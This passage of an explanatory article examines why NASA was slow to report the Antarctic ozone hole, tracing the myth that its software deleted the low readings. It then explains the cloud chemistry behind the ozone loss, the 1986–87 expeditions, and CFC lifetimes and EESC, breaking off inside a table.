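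| *Nature* publishes the full paper | August 1986 | 9 months |

McPeters largely blamed the error at the South Pole for NASA's failure to report the hole first. The dates support this only in part. With correct readings from the South Pole, the team could have been confident by the late summer of 1984, before Shanklin had finished his draft. But if it had still waited for the Prague conference instead of sending the result to a journal, the British paper would have come out first anyway. The backlog and the wait for the conference each delayed the team more than the South Pole error did. The flag itself seems to have caused very little delay, and the sudden jump in flags alerted the team.

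### Signs before 1983

If the readings first crossed 180 DU in October 1983, the flag cannot explain why NASA missed the decline in earlier years. Those readings were low, but mostly not low enough for the software to flag. If the team was nine months behind, it would have had data from four Octobers, 1979 to 1982, on its computers by the autumn of 1983. Steve Norton, who interviewed Shanklin for AIP in 1999, was puzzled that NASA had missed the decline, since it shows up in those years. Shanklin thought somebody probably had to be looking, and that what people notice depends on how they look at the data.

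In Hansen's interview *Discovering the ozone hole* (2012), Bhartia said that there were hints of the hole in 1981 but that the hole was not clear until about 1983. It is uncertain whether anyone noticed the hints at the time or only recognised them later. The team had good reasons to distrust a downward drift in its data, because the instruments had degraded and the expected change in ozone was about 1 percent per decade.

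The Nimbus-4 satellite, launched in 1970, had produced low readings even earlier with an older instrument of the same type. Bhartia and McPeters write that the instrument occasionally measured less ozone over Antarctica than anyone had measured anywhere else, and that nobody could tell whether the values were real. In his letter *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) describes what may have been the first discussion of the problem. He was a programmer on the Ozone Processing Team, which was reprocessing the satellite's data from 1970 and 1971. In the winter of 1978, his job was to plot where the calculation failed.

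Kleespies remembers eight kinds of failure, including an ozone amount below a limit he believes was 200 DU. The failures were mostly over Antarctica. When he showed the plots at a weekly meeting, the senior scientists discussed them for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion, and he went on with his presentation. He gave this account from memory 37 years later, but the date is plausible because NASA's *User's Guide To The Nimbus-4 Backscatter Ultraviolet Experiment Data Sets*, which covers the first year of the same data, came out in January 1978.

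Kleespies says that he had found an early sign of ozone destruction over the pole. This is doubtful, since the data predate the steep fall at Halley by several years. The failures could equally have come from low sunlight, or from natural patches of thin ozone that the standard profiles fitted badly. Still, the plot shows that the team knew years before the ozone hole that its method worked poorly over Antarctica. Being used to problems there may have made the team find later low values less remarkable.

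The 180 DU limit was also slightly self-confirming, because software that treats very low values as failures makes reports of such values less likely. McPeters defended the limit by arguing that nobody had reliably reported less ozone. His argument was not entirely circular, because ground stations worked independently of the satellite and had not found columns that low either.

### Two letters from Cambridge

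On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to Harry Bloxom at NASA's Wallops centre in Virginia, reporting ozone values of around 200 DU at Halley. He asked whether satellite data could confirm them, and wondered whether the 1982 eruption of El Chichón, a volcano in Mexico, might be the cause. Harvey Needleman, who ran the balloon branch at Wallops, replied on 29 November that the letter had gone to Alfred Holland, a colleague involved in ozone measurements.

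Wallops measured ozone from the ground and with balloons and rockets. The satellite data were at Goddard, and Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that Holland contacted anyone there.

Shanklin remembers another letter, to the Satellite Ozone Analysis Center in Livermore, California. In a comment he wrote from Halley in January 2018, under Schmidt's article, he explained that the centre had sent the Survey the times when a satellite would pass over its stations. Observers took extra readings at those times, and the Survey forwarded them by telex. Shanklin says he asked the centre whether the satellites confirmed the low values, and he considers it fortunate that nobody replied. He says the Wallops correspondence was separate, with a group that was running a balloon project at Faraday.

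He may have confused the two letters. In 1999 he told Norton that he had written to Wallops and received one reply, and he connected that letter with the satellite comparisons. Bhartia and McPeters say the Wallops letter did ask about satellite data. Schmidt has posted copies of that letter and its reply. The account of the Livermore letter depends on Shanklin's recollection, but both letters may have existed.

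Bhartia and McPeters argue that the Wallops letter would have made little difference even if it had reached them. Goddard had not yet processed that spring's data, and the team had seen values near 200 DU over Antarctica since 1970. These points explain why nobody could have given Shanklin a useful answer in 1983, but they are less convincing for the following summer, when the team was looking for ground measurements and had only the false 300 DU reading from the South Pole. A letter reporting 200 DU at Halley in the same month would have been evidence that the satellite was right. The team could have asked Cambridge for the rest of the data, and the two groups might have published together.

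### Where the story came from

Friedrich Pukelsheim, a statistician at the University of Augsburg, had heard a version of the story that blamed robust statistics, methods that limit the influence of extreme values. None of the colleagues he asked at conferences could supply any facts. He then found an article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* of 14 November 1987, which reported that NASA's computer code had deliberately excluded the low readings. The journalist, Caroline Möhring, no longer had her material and referred him to the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen. Crutzen also knew the story and suggested that he ask NASA. He did, and in April 1990 he received McPeters's letter, which he published in the IMS Bulletin.

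McPeters traced the story to a colleague's answer on NOVA, an American television science series. He said that the colleague had not been directly involved in processing the ozone data and had got it wrong. The letter does not name the colleague, but Richard Stolarski fits the description. In NOVA's *The Hole in the Sky*, a programme about the 1986 expedition to Antarctica, Stolarski says that NASA scientists went back to their data after the British report, and that the computers had been programmed to "simply drop values that low". The narrator adds that NASA had told its computers to ignore the most interesting part of the data.

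Reporters had good reason to believe the story because Stolarski, a NASA ozone scientist, had told it on television. He could have been sincere but mistaken. Norton told Shanklin he was finding that people just down the hall at NASA had not known what was going on in ozone processing.

The details changed as the story spread. According to Time's *The Heat Is On*, a magazine cover story, the computers dismissed any drop of 30 percent or more. From a normal value of 300 DU, that would put the limit at 210 DU, well above McPeters's figure. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a chapter of a school course, claims that NASA had the computer ignore readings outside the expected range so that it could keep up with the volume of data. The chapter, which asks students what lesson NASA should have learned, also has Farman taking the measurements at Halley in October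 1983, when he was working in Cambridge.

Scientists repeated the story too. Schmidt admits he told it many times before checking it. A reader's comment under his article quotes a milder version from Rowland, in which NASA's program set aside the low values but also reported them for later checking. Stolarski once showed this quotation in a talk and said that Rowland had not got it quite right either, but did not give his own version.

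### How much of it is true

NASA did not delete the readings. If it had, its team could not have drawn a map of October 1983 or published a trend going back to 1979. Farman, who criticized NASA much more harshly than Schmidt does, accepted in his British Library interview that the readings had not been deleted.

NASA had also looked at the low values before it read the British paper. The best evidence is the Prague abstract, which Schmidt has posted. The NASA scientists are the source for its submission date, December 1984, but a conference abstract is much harder to invent afterwards than a memory. The British paper was not ready until around Christmas, so an abstract submitted earlier that month could hardly have been a response to it. Farman also said that NASA knew from about January 1985, before his paper appeared, but it is unclear whether he meant that NASA knew about its own low readings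 or about the British results.

The story is right that the software flagged very low ozone readings as suspect, and that its standard profiles stopped at 200 DU because nobody expected less. Until the team changed the method, the routine results over Antarctica were missing these low readings, which mattered most. NASA also failed to report a decline that had been visible in its data for several years, although the flagging was not the main reason.

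People still disagree about how closely NASA was watching the data. Bhartia and McPeters say that staff found the anomaly within hours of processing the data and analysed it within days. Farman said the software flagged about 70 percent of that October's readings, but nobody was looking and nobody had thought to make it report how much it was setting aside. He complained that NASA would spend millions of dollars on a satellite but would not pay one person to look at the data.

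Farman was not at Goddard, and some of his details are wrong. He thought NASA had no maps until October 1985, two months after Bhartia had shown one in Prague. The 70 percent figure may be just as unreliable. Bhartia and McPeters were at Goddard, but they had a reputation to defend, and their accounts differ by a month on when the team reached the October data. The abstract shows that the team had taken the low values seriously by the end of 1984, but not how quickly anyone noticed the flags that summer. Farman's complaint about staffing fits the earlier years better, when the falling October values were below the expected range for the season but above the threshold, so no flag would have alerted anyone.

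## Why was the loss over Antarctica so much larger than predicted?

Forecasts in the early 1980s predicted a slow loss of ozone, mainly at heights near 40 kilometres. *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues in an international review, reports that by 1987 more than half of the total ozone over Antarctica was disappearing in spring, and as much as 95 percent at some heights between 15 and 20 kilometres. The forecasters were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but their models left out the reactions on cold clouds that release chlorine, and a fast cycle in which chlorine destroys ozone without free oxygen atoms.

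### How clouds release the chlorine

Most chlorine in the lower stratosphere does not harm ozone, because it sits in two stable compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chlorine nitrate forms from chlorine monoxide and nitrogen dioxide:

ClO + NO₂ + M → ClONO₂ + M

M is any other molecule, usually nitrogen or oxygen, that carries away the spare energy. *Polar Ozone*, a chapter by Grose, Jones and colleagues in the 1989 international ozone assessment, gives figures for the air about 18 kilometres above Antarctica. Roughly 2,500 of every trillion molecules there carried chlorine that had already broken free of CFCs. If only gas reactions had been involved, about 10 per trillion should have been chlorine monoxide, so less than half a percent of the available chlorine would have been attacking ozone.

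In winter, no sunlight warms the air over Antarctica, and the polar vortex keeps warmer air out. The southern vortex is colder and steadier than the northern one because the Southern Hemisphere has fewer mountains and coastlines to set off the large atmospheric waves that disturb a vortex. Air inside the vortex also sinks. It carries chlorine from the heights where ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart down to altitudes below 20 kilometres, where the chlorine destroys ozone.

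The stratosphere is very dry, but below about −78 °C nitric acid and water freeze together into small crystals. At about −85 °C water ice forms as well. These crystals make up polar stratospheric clouds, which people had seen since at least the late 1800s. They called the brightest ones mother-of-pearl clouds. In 1982, researchers using a satellite reported that these clouds often formed in the polar winter, many of them too thin to see.

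The two harmless compounds react on the crystals:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

ClONO₂ + H₂O → HOCl + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the crystal. When the Sun returns, even its weak light from near the horizon splits each chlorine molecule into two atoms.

The nitric acid matters because it takes nitrogen out of the air. Otherwise, nitrogen dioxide would soon turn the chlorine monoxide back into chlorine nitrate. Some crystals grow large enough to sink a few kilometres a week, taking their nitrogen with them. Grose and colleagues describe a calculation for the Arctic spring in which severe nitrogen loss doubled the chlorine monoxide left nine days after a cloud had passed.

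### How the chlorine destroys ozone in weeks

The cycle that scientists described in 1974 needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce at 18 kilometres under a low Sun. In 1987, Luisa Molina and Mario Molina proposed one that does without them:

2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M

Cl₂O₂ + light → Cl + ClOO

ClOO + M → Cl + O₂ + M

The first step is the same as in the 1974 cycle, but then two chlorine monoxide molecules join to form the chlorine monoxide dimer, Cl₂O₂. Sunlight breaks a chlorine atom off the dimer, and the remainder soon falls apart into another chlorine atom and ordinary oxygen. The net effect is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂, and both chlorine atoms can react with ozone again.

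The dimer also depends on cold. Above about −63 °C, heat tends to split it before light does, probably back into two chlorine monoxide molecules, and no ozone is lost. The lower stratosphere over Antarctica generally stays colder than that until at least mid-October, several weeks after sunlight has returned.

According to one calculation, Antarctic ozone fell by nearly 2 percent a day in early September 1987, with 71 percent of the loss due to the dimer cycle and 12 percent to a similar cycle in which chlorine monoxide reacts with bromine monoxide. The destruction stops in October, when the clouds have gone and stronger sunlight breaks up nitric acid. This releases nitrogen dioxide, which binds the chlorine.

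Older models included none of this because they covered only reactions between gases. According to Grose and colleagues, chemists had essentially no precedent for reactions driven by ice. Chemists had studied chlorine monoxide's reaction with itself in the laboratory since the 1950s, but in the early work they only postulated that it formed a dimer. A model that averaged the whole globe at each altitude also had no place cold enough for the clouds to form.

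Earlier measurements had suggested that the theory was incomplete. In the late 1970s, John Noxon found that nitrogen dioxide dropped abruptly towards the winter pole, in both hemispheres, to well below what theory allowed. In 1984, Richard McKenzie and Paul Johnston published very low spring values from New Zealand's Antarctic base. Other measurements showed more nitric acid in the polar night than theory predicted. The cloud reactions would cause these changes, but their importance for ozone became clear only after scientists discovered the hole.

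### Three explanations in 1986

When scientists discovered the large ozone loss over Antarctica, they had hardly any other measurements of the stratosphere there. From 1957 to 1973, average ozone at Halley had stayed between 282 and 306 DU throughout September, but satellite data now showed it falling steeply during that month. An explanation therefore had to account for why ozone now fell within a few weeks, as well as why it was declining from year to year.

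Solomon and colleagues used balloon data to show that the loss was largely confined to heights of 10 to 20 kilometres, between August and October. They calculated that reactions between gases alone could not cause it. When they added the reaction of hydrogen chloride with chlorine nitrate on clouds, the calculated ozone loss was consistent with the observations. The calculated changes in nitrogen dioxide and nitric acid were also consistent with observations, which gave a separate check. Michael McElroy and colleagues proposed cloud reactions in the same year and stressed the role of bromine.

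Other researchers thought the air over Antarctica had started to rise in spring instead of sinking. Ozone-poor air from below would then replace ozone-rich air. A rise of about 5 kilometres during September would have been enough to explain the loss. Ka Kit Tung and colleagues suggested that particles from the El Chichón eruption had absorbed sunlight and warmed the air. Jerry Mahlman and Stephen Fels suggested that weaker atmospheric waves in winter had left the polar air unusually cold, so that the returning Sun would make it rise.

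Linwood Callis and Murali Natarajan, of NASA, blamed the Sun's 11-year cycle. Strong solar activity around 1980 could have produced extra nitrogen oxides (NO and NO₂) high in the atmosphere. If these sank into the stratosphere during the polar night, they could destroy ozone in spring. Schmidt considers both alternatives still credible in late 1985. The three explanations made different predictions:

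| Explanation | Height of the greatest loss | Other signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chlorine chemistry | about 10 to 20 km | much chlorine monoxide, little nitrogen oxide |
| Rising air | about 10 to 20 km | much nitrous oxide, and cooling before or during the ozone loss |
| Solar cycle | higher up, with less loss below | much nitrogen oxide |

Nitrous oxide (N₂O), which is different from the nitrogen oxides discussed above, enters the air near the ground and breaks down in the stratosphere. It therefore becomes scarcer with height, so air lifted from below would contain a lot of it.

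### Testing the reaction on ice

When Solomon and colleagues proposed their mechanism, it was uncertain whether the reaction was fast enough on real ice. In 1987, Mario Molina and colleagues passed chlorine nitrate over ice that contained hydrogen chloride. The ice released chlorine gas within a fraction of a second and kept the nitric acid. About 5 to 10 percent of the collisions between chlorine nitrate and the ice led to a reaction, compared with about 2 percent on ice without hydrogen chloride.

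In *Reaction of Chlorine Nitrate with Hydrogen Chloride and Water*, Tolbert, Rossi and colleagues (1987) studied the same reactions at about −88 °C on surfaces that imitated the clouds, and also found them efficient. These experiments showed that the proposed chemistry was possible, but scientists had to measure the gases over Antarctica to find out whether it was happening there.

### The expeditions of 1986 and 1987

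In the Antarctic spring of 1986, Susan Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo, the American station at 78° south. From the ground, the teams measured about 1,000 parts per trillion of chlorine monoxide near 18 kilometres, roughly a hundred times what gas reactions could produce. Chlorine dioxide was 50 to 100 times more abundant than those reactions could explain. Hydrogen chloride was scarce in early September but more than tripled by late October, as expected if chlorine was returning to forms that do not destroy ozone.

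The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment followed in August and September 1987, with two aircraft based at Punta Arenas in southern Chile. The DC-8, a converted airliner, measured the total amounts of gases overhead. The ER-2, a research version of the U-2 spy plane, could fly into the region of ozone loss. *In situ observations of ClO in the Antarctic* summarises 12 ER-2 flights. The plane flew south at an altitude of about 18 kilometres to 72° south, dropped to about 13 kilometres, then turned north, climbed and returned to base.

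The instrument added nitric oxide to the incoming air to turn chlorine monoxide into chlorine atoms, then detected the atoms by making them glow in ultraviolet light. It measured about 10 parts per trillion of chlorine monoxide at 55° south, about 50 at 60° south, and around 800 farther south, inside the vortex.

Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, tracked chlorine monoxide and ozone over ten flights between 23 August and 22 September. Chlorine monoxide inside the vortex was already very high at the start, and it peaked at 500 times its normal level. Only about 15 percent of the ozone there had gone at the start, but by late September the loss had reached 75 percent, after averaging about 2 percent of the original ozone per day.

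On the later flights, chlorine monoxide rose steeply and ozone fell as the plane crossed into the vortex. Even small changes in one gas often matched opposite changes in the other. The graph of these measurements became the best-known evidence against CFCs.

A mirror image alone would not prove much, since the air inside the vortex differs from the air outside in many ways. The timing makes the case much stronger, because the chlorine monoxide was there first and the ozone in the same air disappeared over the following weeks. Researchers could also calculate how fast that much chlorine monoxide should destroy ozone. This was a much better test than the graph in the 1985 British paper.

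In one analysis, which used a newly measured, slower rate for the formation of the dimer, the calculated loss was only about two-thirds of the observed loss. In another, which accounted for the air's movement around the vortex, in and out of sunlight, the two agreed reasonably well even with the slower rate. Grose and colleagues concluded that chlorine chemistry explained at least most of the loss, though air movement may have made small contributions.

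The expeditions produced strong evidence against the other explanations. Nitrous oxide was very low inside the vortex, so the air had been sinking, not rising. Temperatures had shown little or no trend in September, when most of the ozone disappeared, but they had fallen in October and November. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so the ozone loss probably caused this later cooling.

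The nitrogen measurements were equally strong evidence against the solar theory. Nitric oxide inside the vortex had fallen to a few tens of parts per trillion or less, and total reactive nitrogen was 1,000 to 4,000 parts per trillion, compared with a normal level of about 10,000. The ozone loss was also at the wrong height for the theory, and Soviet rocket measurements showed no depletion at 35 kilometres or above.

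Measurements from the DC-8 helped show where the chlorine came from and what had happened to it. CFCs release fluorine as well as chlorine, and the fluorine ends up as hydrogen fluoride, which the cloud reactions do not affect. Towards the pole, hydrogen fluoride increased, as expected in sinking air, but hydrogen chloride fell sharply. The ratio of hydrogen chloride to hydrogen fluoride dropped from about 4 at lower latitudes to less than 1 inside the vortex. Sinking air could not have caused this drop, but the cloud reactions could have. Outside the polar regions, the amounts of both gases matched what would be expected from industrial CFC emissions plus a small natural source of chlorine.

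### Why the loss came so suddenly

Chlorine in the stratosphere had roughly doubled in the 15 years before 1988, while spring ozone over Antarctica had halved. Most of that loss came after the late 1970s, although chlorine had been rising steadily for longer. Part of the reason is that the dimer cycle needs two chlorine monoxide molecules to meet, so its speed depends on the square of their concentration. Doubling the chlorine monoxide makes the cycle four times as fast.

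There may also be a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues describe a proposal by Steven Wofsy and colleagues that rapid destruction begins when

[HCl] > ½ [NOₓ]

The brackets stand for concentrations before the clouds form, and NOₓ is the nitrogen that can still tie up chlorine. The ½ is there because, over the full set of reactions, each molecule of hydrogen chloride uses up two molecules of nitrogen dioxide before the chlorine is back in chlorine nitrate. If the nitrogen dioxide runs out first, the clouds turn the remaining hydrogen chloride into active chlorine, which nothing ties up again.

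Suppose, with invented numbers, that the air holds 2,000 parts per trillion of NOₓ, enough for 1,000 parts per trillion of hydrogen chloride. The table leaves out the reaction with water and assumes that the reactions on the clouds run to completion.

| Hydrogen chloride at the start | Excess over the threshold | Chlorine monoxide produced | Relative speed of the dimer cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
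| 900 | none | almost none | almost 0 |
| 1,100 | 100 | 200 | 1 |
| 1,300 | 300 | 600 | 9 |

Each excess molecule of hydrogen chloride yields two molecules of chlorine monoxide because it reacts with one of chlorine nitrate. Between the last two rows, hydrogen chloride rises by only 18 percent, but the cycle becomes nine times as fast. The real threshold would be less sharp because clouds and nitrogen vary from place to place.

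Temperature matters as much as chlorine. In early 1989, aircraft found more than 1,000 parts per trillion of chlorine monoxide in the Arctic vortex, as much as over Antarctica. But the Arctic air warmed strongly in February, before it got much sunlight, and scientists saw no clear sign of a large ozone loss. Antarctica had a milder spring in 1988 than in 1987. The lowest ozone amounts that a satellite measured above about 16 kilometres were mostly 101 to 109 DU in 1987 and 140 to 145 DU in 1988, although chlorine had not fallen. Weather still affects the size of the hole, and NOAA attributes the unusually large hole of 2026 to a strong vortex.

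The loss can also reinforce itself. With less ozone to absorb sunlight, the air stays cold for longer in spring, which lets clouds persist and destroy more ozone.

But the loss saturates once a layer has almost no ozone left, and in 1987 this had already happened at some heights. Suppose a column holds 300 DU of ozone, with 150 DU in the layer that the clouds affect. Destroying 90 percent of the ozone in that layer leaves 165 DU in the column, and extra chlorine could then remove at most another 15 DU from the layer. The hole could still grow by spreading sideways or to other heights. Because of saturation, the most depleted layers may also hardly change at first when chlorine begins to fall.

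This combination made it very hard to detect the damage early. The models gave little warning of where ozone would be lost or how fast. Ozone measurements from before the late 1970s would not have helped much either, because chlorine can rise for years below a threshold while doing little visible harm. An almost flat ozone record is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the next increase in chlorine.

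Scientists could not immediately forecast the ozone loss once they knew the chemistry. In 1989, four years after the hole's discovery, Grose and colleagues still listed its rapid appearance among the open questions because nobody had successfully reproduced it in a model.

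## How much future depletion was already committed when the hole was found?

Working out how long the chlorine would stay in the air was much easier than modelling the sudden appearance of the ozone hole. Scientists already had roughly the right answer in the 1970s.

Committed depletion is the ozone loss that gases already released will cause, even if emissions stop at once. In 1985 it depended mainly on how much CFC was in the air and how slowly the atmosphere removes it. Because CFCs take time to reach the Antarctic stratosphere, the depletion would last several years longer.

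### Why CFCs last so long

Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, so they last until air carries them up to where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break them down. Air enters the stratosphere mainly over the tropics, rises slowly and sinks again nearer the poles. The light becomes strong enough above about 20 kilometres, but only about 5 percent of the atmosphere's mass is that high, so at any moment nearly all the CFCs are below that height.

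Many CFC molecules also pass through the stratosphere intact. Air in the lower stratosphere at middle latitudes left the lower atmosphere about three years earlier, on average. *A new formulation of equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC)* (Newman, Daniel and colleagues, 2007) estimates that in that time ultraviolet light has broken up about 47 percent of the CFC-11 and only 23 percent of the CFC-12. Much of the rest sinks back into the lower atmosphere and has to rise again before it breaks up. CFC-12 absorbs ultraviolet light more weakly than CFC-11 does, so it usually has to rise higher before it breaks up, and it lasts about twice as long.

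The atmospheric lifetime of a gas is the amount in the air divided by the amount that the atmosphere removes each year. *Lifetimes of Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Substances, Their Replacements, and Related Species* (Ko, Newman and colleagues, 2013), an international review, recommends lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11, with a most likely range of 43 to 67, and 102 years for CFC-12, with a range of 88 to 122. The atmosphere therefore removes about 1.9 percent of its CFC-11 and 1 percent of its CFC-12 each year.

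Nobody can measure a lifetime directly. For CFC-11, the review combined three estimates. Ground measurements and emission records together gave 53 years. Satellite measurements, combined with calculated rates of breakdown, gave 45. Models of the atmosphere gave 55. The reviewers averaged the yearly loss rates, giving more weight to the more certain estimates:

1/τ = 0.36/53 + 0.17/45 + 0.47/55 ≈ 0.019 per year

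Here τ is the lifetime, which comes out at about 52 years. The satellite estimate got the smallest weight because the instruments could not measure in enough detail how steeply the CFC-11 concentration falls with height in the lower stratosphere.

Part of the remaining uncertainty comes from how fast air rises over the tropics. Models with faster-rising air give shorter lifetimes, because more CFC reaches the strong ultraviolet light each year. The lifetime can also change over time. In some models the circulation speeds up by 2100, which would shorten the lifetime, but a thicker ozone layer would block some of the light that destroys CFCs. Ko and colleagues found that these effects tend to cancel in the models.

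Early estimates of CFC lifetimes were surprisingly good. Measurements of CFC-11 that James Lovelock and colleagues made in 1971 and 1972 showed only that its lifetime was longer than 10 years. In 1975 Rowland and Molina estimated 29 to 85 years for CFC-11 and 53 to 205 years for CFC-12. The US National Academy of Sciences narrowed these ranges to 54 and 80 years, respectively, in 1976. The international assessment of 1998 chose 45 and 100 years, and later assessments kept those values until the 2013 review. The next assessment, which NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists for release at the end of 2026, has a chapter on these gases and could revise the figures again.

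Nine years before the ozone hole was announced, the official American estimate of CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime was already within two years of the present estimate. The size and location of the ozone loss surprised scientists, but they should have expected it to persist.

### What happens when emissions fall

A simple equation is enough to follow the amount of a CFC in the air. It treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box:

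dB/dt = E − B/τ

B is the burden, the total amount of the gas in the air. E is the amount that people emit each year, and B/τ is the amount that the atmosphere removes each year. The left-hand side is the rate at which the burden changes. If emissions stop, E is zero and the solution is

B(t) = B(0) × e^(−t/τ)

where B(0) is the burden when emissions stop and t is the number of years since then. After one lifetime, 1/e of the gas remains, or about 37 percent. The table applies the formula to four gases, using the lifetimes from the review. Methyl chloroform is an industrial solvent, and CFC-115 is a much rarer CFC.

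| Gas | Lifetime | Left after 25 years | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methyl chloroform | 5 years | under 1% | almost none | almost none |
| CFC-11 | 52 years | 62% | 38% | 15% |
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| CFC-115 | 540 years | 95% | 91% | 83% |

The uncertainty in the lifetimes affects how much of each gas would remain after 50 years, but the amount is substantial across the most likely range, at 31 to 47 percent of the CFC-11 and 57 to 66 percent of the CFC-12.

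The box is a simplification because its equation assumes that the atmosphere removes the same fraction of a gas every year, wherever people released it and however it has spread. That assumption is accurate enough for a rough calculation with gases that last decades and mix through the whole lower atmosphere, but it would be poor for a gas that lasts only a few weeks.

The equation also shows why modest cuts in emissions would have achieved little. In 1985 the air held about 380 parts per trillion of CFC-12, and the amount was rising by about 17 parts per trillion a year. The atmosphere was removing 380/102, or about 3.7 parts per trillion a year. Emissions had to supply the rise and also replace what was removed, so they were equivalent to about 20.7 parts per trillion a year.

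To stop the concentration of CFC-12 from rising, emissions had to fall 82 percent, from 20.7 parts per trillion a year to the removal rate of 3.7. The necessary cut would be 80 percent if the gas's lifetime were 88 years, and 85 percent if it were 122 years. Halving emissions would have left the concentration rising by 6 to 7 parts per trillion a year.

Holding emissions steady at the 1985 rate would still have nearly tripled the amount of CFC-12 in the air within 50 years. With constant emissions, the burden rises until removal matches emissions, at B = E × τ. For CFC-12, this is 20.7 × 102, or about 2,100 parts per trillion, more than five times the 1985 amount, though it would have taken centuries to get close to that level.

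Even an 82 percent cut in emissions would only have kept CFC-12 at its 1985 level, when the air already held enough chlorine for a large ozone hole. Deeper cuts would have reduced the amount of CFC-12, but fewer molecules would have been removed each year as it declined, so the recovery would have slowed over time.

### Adding up the chlorine and bromine

CFC-11 and CFC-12 are only two of the gases that destroy ozone. The others have different lifetimes, carry different numbers of chlorine or bromine atoms and break up at different speeds. To combine them, scientists use equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), one number for the total ozone-destroying power of the chlorine and bromine in a given part of the stratosphere. Newman and colleagues calculate it as

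EESC = Σ(n × f × ρ) for the chlorine gases + α × Σ(n × f × ρ) for the bromine gases

For each gas, n is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule, and f is the fraction of the gas that has broken up by the time it reaches the region in question. The symbol ρ is the amount of the gas in the air, in parts per trillion, after allowing for the years the air took to get there. The symbol Σ means adding the results for all the gases, and a gas with both chlorine and bromine counts in both sums.

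The factor α is the weight given to bromine, which destroys far more ozone per atom than chlorine because a larger share of it stays in active forms. Newman and colleagues use 60, while an earlier assessment used 45. Any single weight is an approximation, because the true ratio varies with height, latitude and the amount of chlorine present.

Here is the calculation for three gases in Antarctic air, using ground-level amounts for 2000. Halon-1301 is a bromine gas used to fight fires.

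| Gas | Amount (parts per trillion) | Atoms per molecule | Share broken up | Weight | Contribution to EESC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFC-11 | 262.6 | 3 chlorine | 0.99 | 1 | 780 |
| CFC-12 | 538.0 | 2 chlorine | 0.86 | 1 | 925 |
| Halon-1301 | 2.7 | 1 bromine | 0.80 | 60 | 130 |

Halon-1301 was about 200 times scarcer than CFC-12, but it contributed about a seventh as much.

Air over Antarctica has been in the stratosphere for about five and a half years, compared with three years at middle latitudes. It has spent longer at heights with strong ultraviolet light, so nearly all its CFC-11 has broken down. The same gases can therefore destroy much more ozone there. *The NOAA Ozone Depleting Gas Index* (Montzka, Dutton and Vimont, 2024) reports that EESC peaked at about 1,940 parts per trillion over the middle latitudes and 4,150 over Antarctica.

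The age of five and a half years is an average. Any sample of Antarctic air is a mixture, some of which left the lower atmosphere two or three years earlier and some a decade or more. Newman and colleagues therefore add up the ground-level amounts of many past years:

ρ(t) = ∫ ρ₀(t′) × G(t − t′) dt′

Here ρ₀ is the amount at ground level in an earlier year t′, and G is the share of the air that has taken t − t′ years to arrive. The integral runs over all years up to t.

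The mixing delays and flattens the peak. Chlorine from CFC-11 peaked at the ground in 1994, at 809 parts per trillion. In air with an average age of five and a half years, it peaked in 2001, at about 788. The delay was seven years rather than five and a half because CFC-11 had risen much faster before 1994 than it fell afterwards. In 1999 or 2000, some of the mixture still dated from the 1980s, when the air held less CFC-11, so the amount kept rising as newer air replaced the older air.

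### The peak around 2000 and the level of 1980

Industrial countries stopped most production of CFCs and several related gases in the mid-1990s. Montzka and colleagues calculate that the ground-level total of these gases, weighted for their effect over Antarctica, peaked in 1995. Antarctic EESC peaked in 2001 and 2002.

The first decline came mainly from methyl chloroform, not CFCs. Between 1995 and 2002 the weighted total at the ground fell by 217 parts per trillion. Methyl chloroform's contribution fell by 230, because emissions had dropped sharply and the gas lasts only about 5 years, while CFC-12's contribution rose by 39. Once most of the methyl chloroform was gone, further decline depended more on gases that take decades to disappear.

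The decline has therefore been much slower than the rise. Antarctic EESC grew by 607 parts per trillion between 1992 and 2001, then fell by 568 between 2002 and 2024. At the start of 2024 it was 3,583 parts per trillion, still slightly above its level at the start of 1992, although the Montreal Protocol had been in force for 35 years. The treaty has ended more than 99 percent of the production and consumption of the substances it controls, according to WMO (2025), an ozone bulletin from the World Meteorological Organization.

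Scientists usually measure recovery against EESC in 1980, because the ozone hole became easy to detect around then. NOAA's index is 100 at the peak and zero at the 1980 level. It was 71.6 for Antarctica at the start of 2024, so EESC had fallen 28 percent of the way from its peak to the 1980 level. The figures imply a 1980 level of about 2,150 parts per trillion.

The benchmark assumes that the same amount of chlorine and bromine should destroy about the same amount of ozone if temperatures and winds are also the same. Stopping the rise in chlorine and bromine, or bringing them a little below their peak, is not enough, partly because the ozone loss over Antarctica is saturated in some layers.

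The choice of 1980 is partly a convention. October ozone over Halley had probably begun to fall before then, so a return to the 1980 level would leave some man-made loss. Removing all industrial chlorine and bromine would take far longer. But EESC does not have to fall to zero, because some of it comes from natural sources, which supply nearly all the methyl chloride in the air and much of the methyl bromide.

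### If all emissions had stopped in 1985

Suppose people had stopped emitting all ozone-depleting substances at the start of 1985, a few months before the British paper appeared. This was impossible, because CFCs would have kept leaking from refrigerators and foams even if every factory had closed. But calculating the result separates the effect of gases already in the air from that of later emissions.

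The table starts with round figures for 1985 and applies lifetimes of 52 and 102 years. The actual amounts for 2000 come from Newman and colleagues. Those for 2024 are calculated by dividing each gas's contribution to Antarctic EESC, taken from NOAA's index, by the number of chlorine atoms in each molecule and the fraction of the gas that has broken up. All values are in parts per trillion at ground level.

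| Year | CFC-11, actual | CFC-11, emissions stop in 1985 | CFC-12, actual | CFC-12, emissions stop in 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 200 | 200 | 380 | 380 |
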